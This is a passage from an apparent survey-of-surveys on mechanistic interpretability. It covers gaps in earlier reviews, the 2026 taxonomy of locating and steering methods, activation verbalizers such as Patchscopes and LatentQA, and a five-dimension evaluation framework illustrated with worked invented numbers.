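Zhang and colleagues base their transformer diagram on the primer's and describe the residual stream in very similar notation. Barez and colleagues name the safety review, the primer and the practical review among the surveys they build on. A citation is weak evidence of influence, because researchers often cite reviews in an introduction only as background. Reusing a definition or diagram is somewhat stronger evidence. The reviews therefore seem mostly to have recorded an existing consensus about methods and problems, while helping to standardize the terms and diagrams that later authors use.

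### What the common core left out

The Circuits researchers began with image classifiers, but most of the methods in the table developed further on language models. Bereska and Gavves note that there was little work on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and call for more research on models that combine images and text. The existing tools can be useful for image models. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found curve detectors that earlier researchers had missed when they examined its neurons one by one.

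Bereska and Gavves see a more urgent gap in the study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They regard models trained only to predict text as relatively safe, whereas training with rewards tends to produce systems that pursue goals. They want researchers to find out how such systems represent rewards and goals, and which circuits change when developers use rewards to make a language model more helpful.

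The primer and the practical review cover only transformers, and Barez and colleagues still focus mainly on transformers in 2026. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that steering also works in language models with other architectures. But Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem, so the other methods may not carry over.

The reviews cover older research on language processing unevenly. The primer discusses probes of BERT and cites the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng recount that debate in more detail. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes caused severe failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded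 by distinguishing *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which describe what the model actually does.

The same year, Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's 144 attention heads in turn and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng point out that such tests underrate heads that do the same thing as other heads. The backup name movers later caused this problem in the indirect-object circuit, and a reader who starts with that circuit could easily think the problem was new.

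### How the list had changed by 2026

Zhang and colleagues sort methods by what people use them for. They give six ways to locate the relevant part of a model:

- magnitude analysis
- causal attribution
- gradient detection
- probing
- vocabulary projection
- circuit discovery

The survey then describes three ways to steer the model. *Amplitude manipulation* changes how active a part is, *targeted optimization* retrains only selected parts, and *vector arithmetic* adds or subtracts directions. The survey also states which parts of a model each technique applies to. The last part covers eight uses, including safety, multilingual ability and more efficient training.

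The 2024 reviews presented sparse autoencoders as a method, but Zhang and colleagues list the autoencoders' latents among the objects that people can locate and steer, next to neurons and attention heads. This makes the latents easy to fit into a practical procedure, but it treats them as parts of the model even though they belong to a separate network.

Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier reviews don't clearly separate diagnosing a model from changing it. They distinguish the two by purpose, because the same operation can do both. Setting a head's output to zero can show that the head matters to a behavior, and it can also suppress that behavior in a finished product. The second use has to meet a higher standard, since an experimenter can ignore side effects that would make a product worse.

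Specialized surveys show a similar change in the unit of study. In 2022, Sajjad and colleagues surveyed ways to find, interpret and control individual neurons. By 2025, there was enough work on sparse autoencoders for Shu and colleagues to survey them alone. According to Barez and colleagues, that survey covers the autoencoders' architectures, methods for explaining their latents, evaluation and applications. Newcomers who know the basic design from a general review could use it to learn about the many variants.

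Barez and colleagues cover methods up to mid-2026 and give substantial space to topics outside the common core, including *model diffing*, which looks for internal differences between models, and training-data attribution. Attribution methods include searching the training text for exact matches, using influence functions, estimating influence by retraining models, and following how a model changed during training.

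The third topic is *activation verbalizers*, which use a language model to describe activations in words. An early version, Patchscopes, relies on activation patching. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats each item, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", then replaces the activation at the question mark with the one they want to understand. The pattern makes the model likely to name what that activation represents. However, the model wasn't trained to read activations from another prompt, so the replacement can put it in an unusual state and distort the answer.

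LatentQA addresses this by training a language model on examples that each contain an activation, a question and an answer. One example might pair an activation from the end of an instruction to sound triumphant and arrogant with a question about how the assistant writes its replies. The trained model can then answer questions about new activations in ordinary language. But it may only recover the original prompt from the activation and infer the answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common, so a fluent and correct answer is not enough to show that the trained model describes the original model's own processing.

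Only part of this list was new. Bereska and Gavves had described Patchscopes as an extension of patching in 2024, as had Ferrando and colleagues, whose primer also had a paragraph on training-data attribution. Bereska and Gavves had given causal abstraction a section, but Barez and colleagues discuss it only briefly because it needs a separate theoretical framework.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

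Barez and colleagues also respond to the shared complaint about weak evaluation. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, circuits by how well they recover a behavior, and steering vectors by how much they change a behavior, although people may use all three to control a model. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for comparing them.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
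|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the identified parts explain? | Share of performance that a reconstruction preserves |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or rephrased prompts |
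| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior? | Performance without the parts, and with only those parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions about the model |

Each dimension has several measures because one can hide what another reveals. The following numbers are invented to show how they work.

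For **attribution faithfulness**, suppose a method gives an attention head scores of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and removing the head lowers the model's logit difference by 2, 4 and 6. The scores correlate perfectly with the true effects but are only half as large, which shows up in the average error of 2.

For **completeness**, one measure is *loss recovery*, which shows how much of a model's performance survives when a reconstruction replaces the original activations:

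(loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

If the original loss is 3, replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 8, and replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives 3.5, the score is (3.5 − 8)/(3 − 8), or 90 percent. Barez and colleagues also allow average activations as the comparison. If those raise the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction scores (3.5 − 5)/(3 − 5), or 75 percent. Two papers can therefore report different scores for equally good autoencoders. This use of "completeness" also differs from the test of that name that Wang and colleagues applied to the indirect-object circuit.

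Researchers measure **stability** across rephrased prompts by dividing the variance of an intervention's effects by the average of their squares and subtracting the result from 1. Effects of 1 and 3 on two phrasings have a variance of 1 and an average square of 5, so their stability is 0.8. Effects of 2 and −2 have a stability of 0, because the intervention helps with one phrasing and hurts equally with the other. To test the stability of dictionaries and circuits, researchers can repeat the whole analysis with different random seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did with sparse autoencoders.

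Two of the three measures of **causal validity** are *necessity*, the share of performance that disappears without the identified parts, and *sufficiency*, the share that remains when only those parts work normally. If a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough, each route has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Reporting only necessity would make a route look useless, and reporting only sufficiency would make it look like the whole explanation.

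The other measure, *specificity*, divides the effect on the target behavior by the total effect on that behavior and a set of others. If removing a part lowers the target score by 6 and two other scores by 1 each, specificity is 6/8, or 0.75. If researchers instead measure ten other behaviors, and each score drops by 1, the same part has a specificity of 6/16, or about 0.38. Specificity scores are therefore comparable only when researchers use the same set of behaviors.

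Researchers can measure **human interpretability** by asking people to predict what a model will do, with and without an explanation, and comparing their accuracy. If accuracy rises from 65 to 80 percent with the explanation, the gain is 15 percentage points. Researchers can also check whether the explanation helps people correct the model's errors, and whether different people understand it in the same way.

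Some benchmarks already cover parts of this framework. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features of a given concept. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders on reconstruction and on practical tasks, such as removing gender bias. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report all five dimensions, including unfavorable results. They also want methods compared with random directions, single neurons and, where labels are available, probes. They acknowledge that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary, that studies with people are slow and expensive, and that a method may do well on factual recall but badly on reasoning.

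The disagreement about features also affects the human test. If Bereska and Gavves are right that models use features no person would recognize, a method could identify such a feature correctly without helping anyone predict what the model will do.
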